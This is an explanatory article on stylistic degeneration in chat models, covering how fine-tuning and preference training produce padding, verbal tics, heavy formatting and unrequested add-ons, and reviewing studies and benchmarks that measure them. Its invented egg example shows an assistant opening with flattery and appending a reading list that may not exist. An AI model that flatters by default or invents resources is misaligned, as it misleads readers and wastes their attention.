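# Stylistic degeneration in chat model outputs: causes and mitigation

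## What is stylistic degeneration, and how is a chat model trained?

Stylistic degeneration is a habit of form that training has made more frequent in a language model's answers than the task or the reader calls for. It affects chat models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and an invented example shows what it looks like. Someone asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk sets hard. A direct answer:

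> About ten minutes in boiling water for a medium egg. Put it in cold water afterwards so that it stops cooking.

And a degenerate one:

> Great question! Boiling the perfect egg is not just about timing, it's about technique. Let's delve into it:
>
> - **Time:** Boil the egg for about ten minutes.
> - **Size:** This works for a medium egg.
> - **Cooling:** Move it to cold water afterwards so that it stops cooking.
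>
> Helpful resources:
>
> - The Ultimate Guide to Boiled Eggs
> - Egg Safety 101
>
> Would you like me to suggest some recipes that use hard-boiled eggs?
>
> #EggTips #CookingHacks #Breakfast

Both answers give the same cooking advice, but the second uses more than three times as many words, and the reader has to read past a compliment to find the figure of ten minutes. This style counts as degeneration when a model uses it by default, whatever the question, rather than in a single answer.

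### Five kinds of habit

The egg answer contains five kinds of habit. The most visible is formatting with bullets, headings, bold type and emojis. *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, from the public radio station WHYY, lists frequent subheadings and bold type among the signs that people online now associate with machine writing. Bullets suit a sequence of steps or a set of options to compare, but here they split two short sentences into labelled fragments.

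Padding means words that lengthen an answer without adding information the reader needs. The compliment and the sentence about technique are padding, as are hedges around a claim that nobody doubts and closing paragraphs that repeat the answer. Developers noticed padding early. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the model's remaining mistakes.

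A lexical tic is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than comparable human writers do. "Delve" is the best-known example. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training chat models, Nathan Lambert gives "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" as signatures of early chat models. None of these expressions is wrong in itself, and they are tics only because models use them so often.

Rhetorical constructions are habits of sentence structure that don't depend on the particular words used. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who have to clean up such writing, keep a catalogue of these constructions. Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) picks out two from that catalogue: the "negative parallelism" ("not only this but also that") and grouping things in threes. Em dashes also belong in this category. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces the editors'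 complaint that models use dashes where people would more likely use commas or brackets, and to emphasize clauses the way a salesman would.

The last kind is text that the model adds after it has answered, such as hashtags, a reading list or an offer of recipes. This kind is the easiest to recognise because the answer is complete without it.

These kinds overlap. "Great question!" is padding in one answer and also a lexical tic if it opens every answer. Sorting them is still useful because they may have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another, as when a rule against bullet points doesn't stop a model from complimenting the question.

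### Loops, errors and requests

In an older technical sense, "degeneration" means output that is bland or incoherent, or that "gets stuck in repetitive loops". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used the word this way and attributed the problem to decoding. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability, and a decoding rule then picks one. Beam search, a rule that looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability, made OpenAI's GPT-2 repeat the name of one Mexican university over and over in a news story about unicorns. Such loops persist because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. This excludes the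 many unlikely tokens but keeps some variety among the likely ones.

Decoding may only partly explain the loops. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) ties them to repetition in the training data. The problem persists, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) returns to it for current sampling methods. The egg answer has a different problem. A loop appears within a single output, where any reader can see it, but the egg answer is fluent throughout. Its sameness shows only when questions about eggs, tax and a bereavement all get the same compliment and the same bullets.

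Stylistic degeneration is also separate from factual error. Everything in the egg answer could be true. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) also separates factuality from style in its analysis of "slop". This is the popular word for text that reads as mass-produced, and it has no agreed technical definition. A single line can have both faults. The reading list is a fabrication as well as a bad habit if no page called "Egg Safety 101" exists.

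The term also excludes a style that somebody asked for. A user who requests a photo caption may well want hashtags, and the company that runs the model can request a style too. The first edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2024) guidelines for how its models should behave, made a chatty style and markdown (simple marks that produce headings, lists and bold type) the default for interactive use, with minimal formatting elsewhere. Some of the formatting that irritates readers is therefore a product decision rather than an accident of training.

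Whether a closing offer is useful depends on context. In a later edition of the same document, OpenAI (2025) approves of an answer to a question about popular colleges in Rochester that lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and ends by inviting the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. That invitation is useful because the model had to guess which Rochester the user meant, whereas the offer of egg recipes doesn't address any such guess. Wikipedia's editors similarly caution that the signs in their catalogue that involve punctuation and formatting may not hold outside Wikipedia. Readers also like some of these features, at least some of the time, so finding out what "the reader calls for" requires asking readers.

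Stylistic degeneration is therefore a matter of how often a habit appears. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins in their metaphors, says that one "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming". The goblins became a problem because they kept appearing. Human writers have tics too, but there are many writers and their tics differ. A single chat model writes for a very large public, and a person who uses it every day sees the same flourish every day. The flourish soon stops carrying any information. If a model compliments every question, for example, users can't learn anything about a particular question from the compliment.

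This also means nobody can diagnose the fault from one answer, which is awkward because much of a chat model's training relies on people who look at one question at a time.

### From text prediction to an assistant

To train a chat model, a developer first gathers trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, and adjusts a model until it gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's *Lecture 1* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on that base, replies in a complete sentence and adds the dates of Bush's two terms, an unrequested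 detail that few readers would mind.

A base model can produce any style in its training data and has no fixed style of its own. For example, it learned to write hashtags from social media posts, and it tends to write them when the text so far looks like such a post.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a model answer $y$, and training lowers this quantity:

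$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the sum, so the model learns only to write answers. The sum weights every token of the answer equally, which matters for style. If an example about eggs ends with an offer of recipes, each word of the offer is as much a target as the word "ten".

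InstructGPT's fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors wrote the example answers. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert says a typical set now has around a million prompts, and that the dominant approach is synthetic data, in which a strong language model writes the answers. A new model may therefore learn its style from an older one.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Imitation is limited because somebody has to produce the good answer first. Judging is easier, since most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Nobody can write down "helpful" as a formula, so developers show a judge two answers to one prompt and record which one the judge prefers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this preference data "the proxy signal" that stands in for the missing formula. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank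 between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Any two of their trained labellers agreed on a pair about 73 per cent of the time, so a good share of the labels would have been different with another labeller.

The record includes the labeller's choice but not the reason for it. A labeller might choose the long egg answer because the bullets look tidy, because cold water has its own line, or despite the hashtags, and the data would be the same in each case. The labeller also sees the compliment only in this answer, so has no particular reason to mark it down for appearing in many others.

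From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives an answer a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number after reading the whole answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

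Suppose the short egg answer, A, has a score of 2 and the long one, B, has a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 judges in 100 will choose the short answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that make the judges' choices probable. It does this by lowering $-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the short answer and 1.31 if the judge picked the long one. In the second case, the training step moves the two scores closer together, and enough such cases would reverse their order.

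Lambert describes Bradley-Terry as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and two of its simplifications affect style. First, it places every answer on one scale, so if half the judges love bullets and the other half hate them, the reward model learns to be nearly indifferent to them, which matches neither group's preference. Second, it combines accuracy, tone, length and layout into a single score, which doesn't show how many points came from the correct cooking time and how many from the bold type.

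### Optimising against the reward

In the last stage the chat model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. This whole procedure, from preference labels to the final policy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective, in words, is reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting point. In symbols:

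$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points of reward.

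The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on the sort of text it has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give that reason and a second one: without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. They also write out the policy that solves the problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

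Under this formula, if two answers have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. The penalty therefore does nothing to reduce a habit learned from the fine-tuning examples. If anything, it helps preserve the habit, since dropping it would also move the model away from the reference. The penalty does limit new habits and the growth of old ones, but less so as $\beta$ gets smaller.

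Developers can pursue this objective in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of their tokens depending on whether the answer scored better or worse than expected. PPO also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in any one update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). This is separate from the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the starting model overall.

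Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

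In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers to a prompt, scores them all with a reward model, and shows the user the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the chat model itself. If the developer then fine-tunes the chat model on the highest-scoring answers, the method becomes rejection sampling, and the chat model learns to imitate whatever the reward model scored highest.

An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a question and two answers and told to pick the better answer or declare a tie. Developers use LLM judges to compare finished models and to label preference pairs in place of people, because the judges are cheap and quick. A judge that favors bullet points can therefore affect both what a model learns and how well it scores in evaluations.

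By 2026, the training sequence had more stages than InstructGPT's three. The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Lambert reports that developers have moved much of their effort to this stage, while preference training continues but gets less attention and changes more slowly. Because the program checks only the final result and not the prose around it, the model still has to learn how an answer should read from the preference stages.

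## How can a stylistic habit be measured?

A stylistic habit shows only across many answers, so the most direct way to measure one is to collect many answers, count the words and phrases in them, and compare the counts with human writing. This works well for a word like "delve" but less well for padding, which has no fixed wording, so researchers have asked professional editors to judge it. More recent benchmarks combine several counts into one score. All of these methods compare the model with a norm, even if it is only an editor's own sense of good writing, and a different norm can reverse the result.

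### Counting words against human text

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small chat model, write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts posted on Reddit. For each word or short phrase $p$ they then computed a frequency ratio:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

A stylistic habit can be measured by dividing how often a pattern occurs in a model's text by how often it occurs in human text. If a model uses a word 50 times per million words and people use it 5 times, the ratio is 10. In one study, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara", 3,833 for "unsettlingly" and 2,882 for "shimmered". The researchers removed very common words before counting phrases, so "his heart hammered against his ribs" became "heart hammered ribs", which had a ratio of 1,192.

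Because these ratios have the human frequency in the denominator, a very rare word can get an enormous ratio from modest use. Elara, for example, is a moon of Jupiter that hardly anyone writes about. A model that used "however" twice as often as people do would have a ratio of only 2 for that word, yet a reader might find the repetition more tiresome. A high ratio means that a word is distinctive of the model, but the raw count is needed to tell how often a reader will meet it. The raw count can also be high, as when Mistral Small 3.1 produced the phrase "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

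If a word never occurs in the human corpus, the ratio of its frequency in model output to its frequency in human text is undefined. Paech and colleagues put such words on a separate list with its own quota. When they compiled a list of patterns to remove from Gemma's writing, they took the top 920 words that also occur in human text and the top 80 that don't. For two-word phrases, the quotas were 300 and 200. The data don't determine these quotas. A word missing from the corpus could be a real tic, an invented name or a misspelling, and you can't tell which from the count.

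The team also drew up a profile of this kind for each of 67 models, listing the 120 words with the highest ratios, along with 40 two-word and 40 three-word phrases. A pattern had to appear in answers to at least three prompts, to exclude cases such as a character's name repeated throughout one long story. "Flickered" was among the 120 words for 66 of the 67 models (98.5 per cent). "Muttered" and "leaned" were on 82 per cent of the lists, and the phrase "voice barely whisper" was on 69 per cent. Profiles were more similar within a model family than between families.

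So much overlap between competing developers suggests a common cause, but the genre may explain some of it. The baseline for single words was wordfreq, which drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, according to Slashdot's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*. Encyclopaedia articles rarely describe people muttering or leaning, so a human novelist would probably also score high on "muttered", "nodded" and "whispered" against that baseline. "Containment" and "addendum", which are on about three quarters of the lists, look more like the influence of particular prompts. The evidence from phrases is better, because Paech and colleagues compared those with other fiction, taken from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg. The whole profile applies only to creative writing. Measuring a model's tics in business email would require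 new prompts and a new baseline.

Rhetorical constructions are even harder to count. To find "It's not X, it's Y", Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns many lines long, with dozens of exceptions for ordinary sentences with the same structure. They found the construction up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. A word count also can't separate clichés from apt uses, because it counts "tapestry" the same way in a story about a city as in an essay about weaving.

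### Asking editors to mark the text

Shaib and colleagues started from readers' complaints instead of word lists. They asked 19 people who work in language technology, writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define "slop", and sorted the replies into seven codes under three themes. Information utility covers density (how much the text conveys for its length) and relevance. Information quality covers factuality and bias. Style quality covers structure, coherence and tone. Irrelevance was the most common complaint, appearing in nine replies, followed by factual error and repetition with seven each.

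Three professional copy-editors then applied the codes to news articles and to short answers to search queries. For each text, an editor first judged whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each a code. All three annotated the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgements.

The editors agreed fairly well about where the trouble was. Between 64 and 80 per cent of what one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlighting, depending on the pair. On the yes-or-no question they hardly agreed at all. The usual statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement that two judges reached with the agreement they would have reached by luck:

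$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In this study, editors called an average of 36 texts in 100 slop. If two editors each did so independently, both would say yes to about 13 texts (0.36 × 0.36) and both would say no to about 41 (0.64 × 0.64), so they would agree on about 54. If they actually agree on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

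For the three pairs of editors, kappa was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On the news articles alone it ranged from −0.15 to 0.29. Shaib and colleagues point out that kappa can be low for a rare label even when editors usually agree. If two editors each flag only 5 texts in 100, they would agree on about 90 by chance, and even 92 agreements give a kappa of just 0.16. But at 36 per cent the label here isn't very rare, so rarity can't account for much of the disagreement. The team also computed Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less sensitive to rare labels. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 overall and from 0.12 to 0.42 on news, which is higher but still low.

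Agreement on the individual codes varied a good deal:

| Code | What the editors marked | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 |
| Bias | A missing or unsuitable point of view | 0.73 |
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.55 |
| Coherence | Sentences or paragraphs that don't hang together | 0.51 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question | 0.24 |
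| Tone | Stiff, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns, such as too many bullets | 0.15 |

Density, the code closest to padding, scores reasonably well. Structure, which covers the formatting habits and stock patterns that people complain about most, scores lowest, although it reached 0.51 on the news articles alone. Kappa stays below 0.2 for every code, so even the highest scores are less reliable than they look.

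The editors disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. One marked nearly 13 passages per news article and another fewer than 4. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to get a "yes" (correlation 0.63), so the verdicts do reflect features of the text, but these include content as well as style. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure were the best predictors of a "yes", while in the news articles style and relevance mattered more. A low slop rate could therefore mean that a model writes plainly, or only that it gets its facts right.

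Shaib and colleagues had little success automating the editors' judgements. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the same guide as the editors, but the models agreed with the humans only about as often as chance would predict (kappa from −0.01 to 0.03). The models labelled between 3 and 8 per cent of texts as slop, while the humans labelled about 34 per cent. Statistical classifiers did somewhat better. The best of them, which used only sentence structure, ranked a sloppy text above a clean one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

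Annotation of this kind also shares a weakness with preference labelling, because the editor reads one text at a time.

### Scoring repeated attempts at one task

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gives each model the same writing task up to ten times. The benchmark has 112 tasks (30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts), and 18 models produced 19,928 answers to them. The three researchers work for Slashy, which makes an AI email client, and they disclose that the ranking bears on which models the company buys. They released the answers and the scoring code, so anyone can recompute the scores.

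The benchmark has four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

*Length inflation* compares an answer with the maximum length that the task allows. For an answer of $n$ words and a maximum of $u$, the inflation is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \frac{n}{u} - 1\right)$$

If a task allows at most 70 words, a 105-word answer gets 105/70 − 1 = 0.5, and an answer of 70 words or fewer gets 0. The model's score is the average of these figures multiplied by 100, capped at 100.

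That average is very sensitive to a few extreme answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the worst length score of all 18 models, 19.2, yet its median answer is 28 per cent below the maximum length allowed. Three replies of more than 2,000 words to a task that asked for 25 to 70 caused the high score. A reply of 2,450 words has an inflation of 34, as much as 68 replies of 105 words combined. If the scorer had capped each answer's inflation at 1 before averaging, DeepSeek's score would have been 8.3. The measure also misses padding in answers under the limit, and every model's median answer is under the limit.

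*Repeated openers* are the reason for the ten attempts. The scorer takes the first five words of each answer and finds the share $p$ of the $N$ answers that begin with the most common opening. Even if all ten openings differ, that share is 1/10, so the formula subtracts this minimum and rescales:

$$T = 100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

If 6 of 10 answers begin with the same five words, the score is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.56, or 56 points. For a whole model, the scorer averages $p$ over the tasks before applying the correction. Mistral Large scored 91.2, so on average about 92 per cent of its answers to a task began with the same five words. Only exact matches count, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" are different openers.

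Some repetition is ordinary politeness. In emails, the most common opener was usually a greeting to the person named in the prompt, so Roongta and colleagues rescored the answers without greetings and headings. Every model improved, by between 1.2 and 8.7 points, but the ranking hardly changed and Mistral Large still scored 90.0. Repetition also depends on the task. For one follow-up email, 78 per cent of answers across all 18 models began with the same five words.

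*Paragraph rhythm* is about how much the paragraphs in an answer vary in length. The scorer takes the standard deviation of paragraph length, averages it over the model's answers to get $v_m$, and compares that with the human average $v_h$:

$$R = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_m}{v_h}\right)$$

If the human figure were 20 words and the model's 15, the score would be 25. The measure works only for email. Paragraphs can't be recovered from the human essays and social posts in the reference collections, and in workplace chat all 18 models score 0 because they vary their paragraphs more than people do.

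*Lexical tells* are set expressions and constructions, including "reach out", "delve", the em dash, grouping in threes and "not X but Y". A tell scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do, and the score rises linearly to 100 at three times the human rate. If people never use the expression, the model scores a flat 50 for using it at all. Of 64 combinations of tell and type of writing, the median model scored 0 on 33 and 100 on 15, and only one fell on the sliding part of the scale between those values. "Delve" and "tapestry", probably the two most famous tics, were among the zeros.

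The overall score is a weighted sum, where $C$ is length inflation and $L$ is the score for tells:

$$0.35\,C + 0.30\,T + 0.20\,R + 0.15\,L$$

When the human texts have no rhythm figure, the other three weights are increased to make up for the missing one. The benchmark's developers chose the weights themselves rather than fitting them to readers' judgements.

### The ranking and its stability

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the lowest overall score at 21.1, and Mistral Large had the highest at 40.6. The separate measures are more informative than the total:

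| Model | Length | Openers | Rhythm | Tells | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 4.7 | 91.2 | 6.1 | 43.2 | 40.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.8 | 65.8 | 6.9 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.6 | 56.3 | 18.3 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2 | 24.8 | 1.2 | 43.0 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 21.1 |

Mistral Large ranks last almost entirely because of its openers, but it is among the better models on length. Someone who wants short replies and will only ever read one might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far ahead overall.

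Roongta and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights to test how much the weights affect the ranking. Mistral Large came last in 97 per cent of the draws and Kimi K2.6 came first in 58 per cent, but none reproduced the full order of the 18 models. They also resampled the tasks 500 times to test how much the ranks depended on the choice of tasks. Only Mistral Large kept a single rank, while DeepSeek V4 Pro could have finished anywhere from eighth worst to best. Results also varied with the type of writing. DeepSeek scored 13.5 on workplace chat and 40.4 on social posts, and Kimi K2.6 didn't come first in any of the four types. Both Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large ran through resellers whose default settings may differ from the developers' own, so even the first and last places apply to models in a particular setup.

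Outside evidence didn't settle the ranking in the middle of the table either. Visitors to a public website saw two answers to the same task and picked the sloppier one. The site used their votes to compute Elo ratings, which come from chess and change for both players after each result. These ratings had almost no correlation with the benchmark scores (−0.115, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.55 to 0.37). There may have been too few votes. When Roongta and colleagues simulated 18 equally sloppy models, chance alone spread their ratings about as widely as those of the real models.

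They also sent 18 of the texts to Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, which correctly labelled every one 100 per cent AI-generated. Because the scores were all the same, they couldn't be used to rank the texts.

Roongta and colleagues also considered measuring lexical diversity, the variety of words within a text, since low diversity is a plausible sign of mass-produced prose. They dropped the measure because the texts from all 18 models were more diverse than the human texts in all four types of writing.

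### Which human writing?

That result contradicts a common belief about AI prose, mostly because of the human texts chosen for comparison. The benchmark's human norm for email is messages sent by employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The norm for essays is blog posts, for social media it is tweets from before the character limit was raised, and for workplace chat it is Discord messages from open-source software projects. Roongta and colleagues chose texts from before ChatGPT so that none could contain its output. But many of the tweets and chat messages are only a few words long, and measures of word variety are unreliable on very short texts.

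Email is the fairest comparison because the lengths are similar. MTLD is roughly the number of words a text can run before repetition pulls its share of distinct words below a fixed level. The Enron messages averaged 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. But Enron's staff were writing quick notes to colleagues, and a comparison with edited journalism might give a different result. Roongta and colleagues note that earlier research found less variety in newer models than in older ones, and in drafts changed by a writing assistant than in people's originals. These findings can all be true, since a model can use more varied words than an Enron employee within one email and still begin ten emails the same way.

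How far models' em dash use departs from people's depends on the human writing used for comparison. In the benchmark's four human collections, the rate ranges from zero to 0.041 per 1,000 words. The models range from 0.5 to 26.7, so even the lowest model rate is about twelve times the highest human rate. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) instead used eight published essays of criticism, journalism and technical writing, which averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Twelve models writing essays ranged from 0 to 10.62, so none exceeded the highest rate among the human essays.

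GPT-4o was one of the twelve, with 4.12 em dashes per 1,000 words. Under SlopBench's rule for tells, the score for that rate would depend on the human writing used for comparison. It would be 100 against the blog posts, where the human rate is 0.026, and the flat 50 against the Enron emails, which contain no em dashes. Against Freeburg's essays it would be about 14, because 4.12 is only 1.28 times their average of 3.23.

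Eight essays are a small sample, and professional essayists are hardly typical writers. But the near-zero rates in the older collections are also doubtful. Most keyboards have no em-dash key, so many people type two hyphens or nothing, and a count of em-dash characters misses the hyphens. Software can also remove the mark later. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, first looked for em dashes in PubMed, the largest database of medical abstracts, and found none. The database converts punctuation to plain characters and keeps the typographic forms in only about 0.6 per cent of abstracts, so using it as a baseline would wrongly suggest that doctors never use em dashes.

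Czuma then used medRxiv, a server for medical papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, because its files keep the original characters. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 4.23 per cent of papers had at least one em dash in their Discussion section. The share was still about 4 per cent in 2023, then rose to 8.0 per cent in 2024 and 20.3 per cent in 2025. The share hardly changed in routine sections such as the acknowledgements, which authors have less reason to polish with a chatbot. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but it doesn't prove that they caused the rise or show which papers used them.

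Recent "human" writing is a poor baseline because some of it probably comes from the models under test. Older writing avoids that problem, but comparing a model's output with it confuses the model's habits with changes in language, keyboards and subject matter. The same trade-off applies to word counts. Paech and colleagues used wordfreq as their baseline for single words, but its creator stopped updating it because AI text had polluted its sources, as Slashdot reported, so it will fall further behind human usage every year.

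A better comparison would have people and models do the same task at the same time. The news articles that Shaib and colleagues used come close. A model wrote each machine article from the headline of a real one, so each has a human counterpart on the same subject for the same kind of reader. SlopBench has no such pairs, and Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that their collections can't show what a person would have written for any given task. To find out, someone would have to pay people to write the 112 emails, essays, messages and posts, and make sure they didn't have a chatbot write them.

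## Which habits come from the examples used in fine-tuning?

A chat model shares its pretraining with its base model, so a habit that only the chat model has must come from later training or from the way people prompt it. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used this fact to look for the origin of several habits. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, blog posts and film scripts. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage, so every machine text had a human counterpart on the same subject and in the same genre.

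Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in texts from several language models. They tested the base and "instruct" (chat) versions of Meta's Llama 3 at two sizes, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base versions. The chat models used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at about one and a half to two times the human rate. The base versions of Llama stayed closer to the human rate on both features.

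The differences in vocabulary were larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts, typically once or twice in each. The instruct version of Llama 3 70B used "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times. The base models' most overused words look accidental by comparison. For Llama 3 8B, the top word was "Deborah", at 52 times the human rate, largely because the model fell into a loop in one text and repeated the name 308 times.

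Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar test on 16 models in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. In English, the base version of the largest Llama 3.1 came closest to the human originals. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other.

Later training can also remove a habit. Freeburg had Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base version produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and a fair amount of markdown, while the instruct version produced no em dashes and less markdown. Ten essays per version is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that base models are free of these habits and that later training introduces them.

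These comparisons show that pretraining alone doesn't explain most of the tics, but they can't show which later stage does. An instruct model has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and neither Meta nor OpenAI documents the process in enough detail to separate their effects. Other study designs leave even more possible causes. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), for example, compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones, so a difference could come from the tuning or from the models' age.

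### What imitation does on its own

Chat models that have had only supervised fine-tuning are useful for answering this question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared three chat models with their base models, and two of them, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had each chat model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

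Of the tokens that Llama 2's chat version produced, 77.7 per cent were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2 per cent were among its three most likely. Across the three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three, or about 15 to 21 tokens in a 300-token answer.

Those few tokens mostly concerned style or safety. They included "Great" (as in "Great question"), "Here" before a list, the "1" that starts a numbered list, and "Remember" before closing advice. The lists were similar for all three pairs, so imitation without preference training is enough to produce much of the familiar assistant style.

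Fine-tuning can also shape the three quarters of an answer that it seems to leave untouched, because the base model's ranking at each position depends on the preceding words, which the chat model wrote. A few changed tokens can therefore determine the form of the rest of the answer. Once an answer has begun "Great question! Here are some", a list is the likely continuation for the base model too. Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts near the start of answers, which fits this explanation.

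In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether padding comes from the examples. They found that models trained on longer example answers wrote longer answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 long and detailed answers drawn from question-and-answer forums, and separately fine-tuned the same base model on a version in which GPT-4 had cut each answer down to what the question needed.

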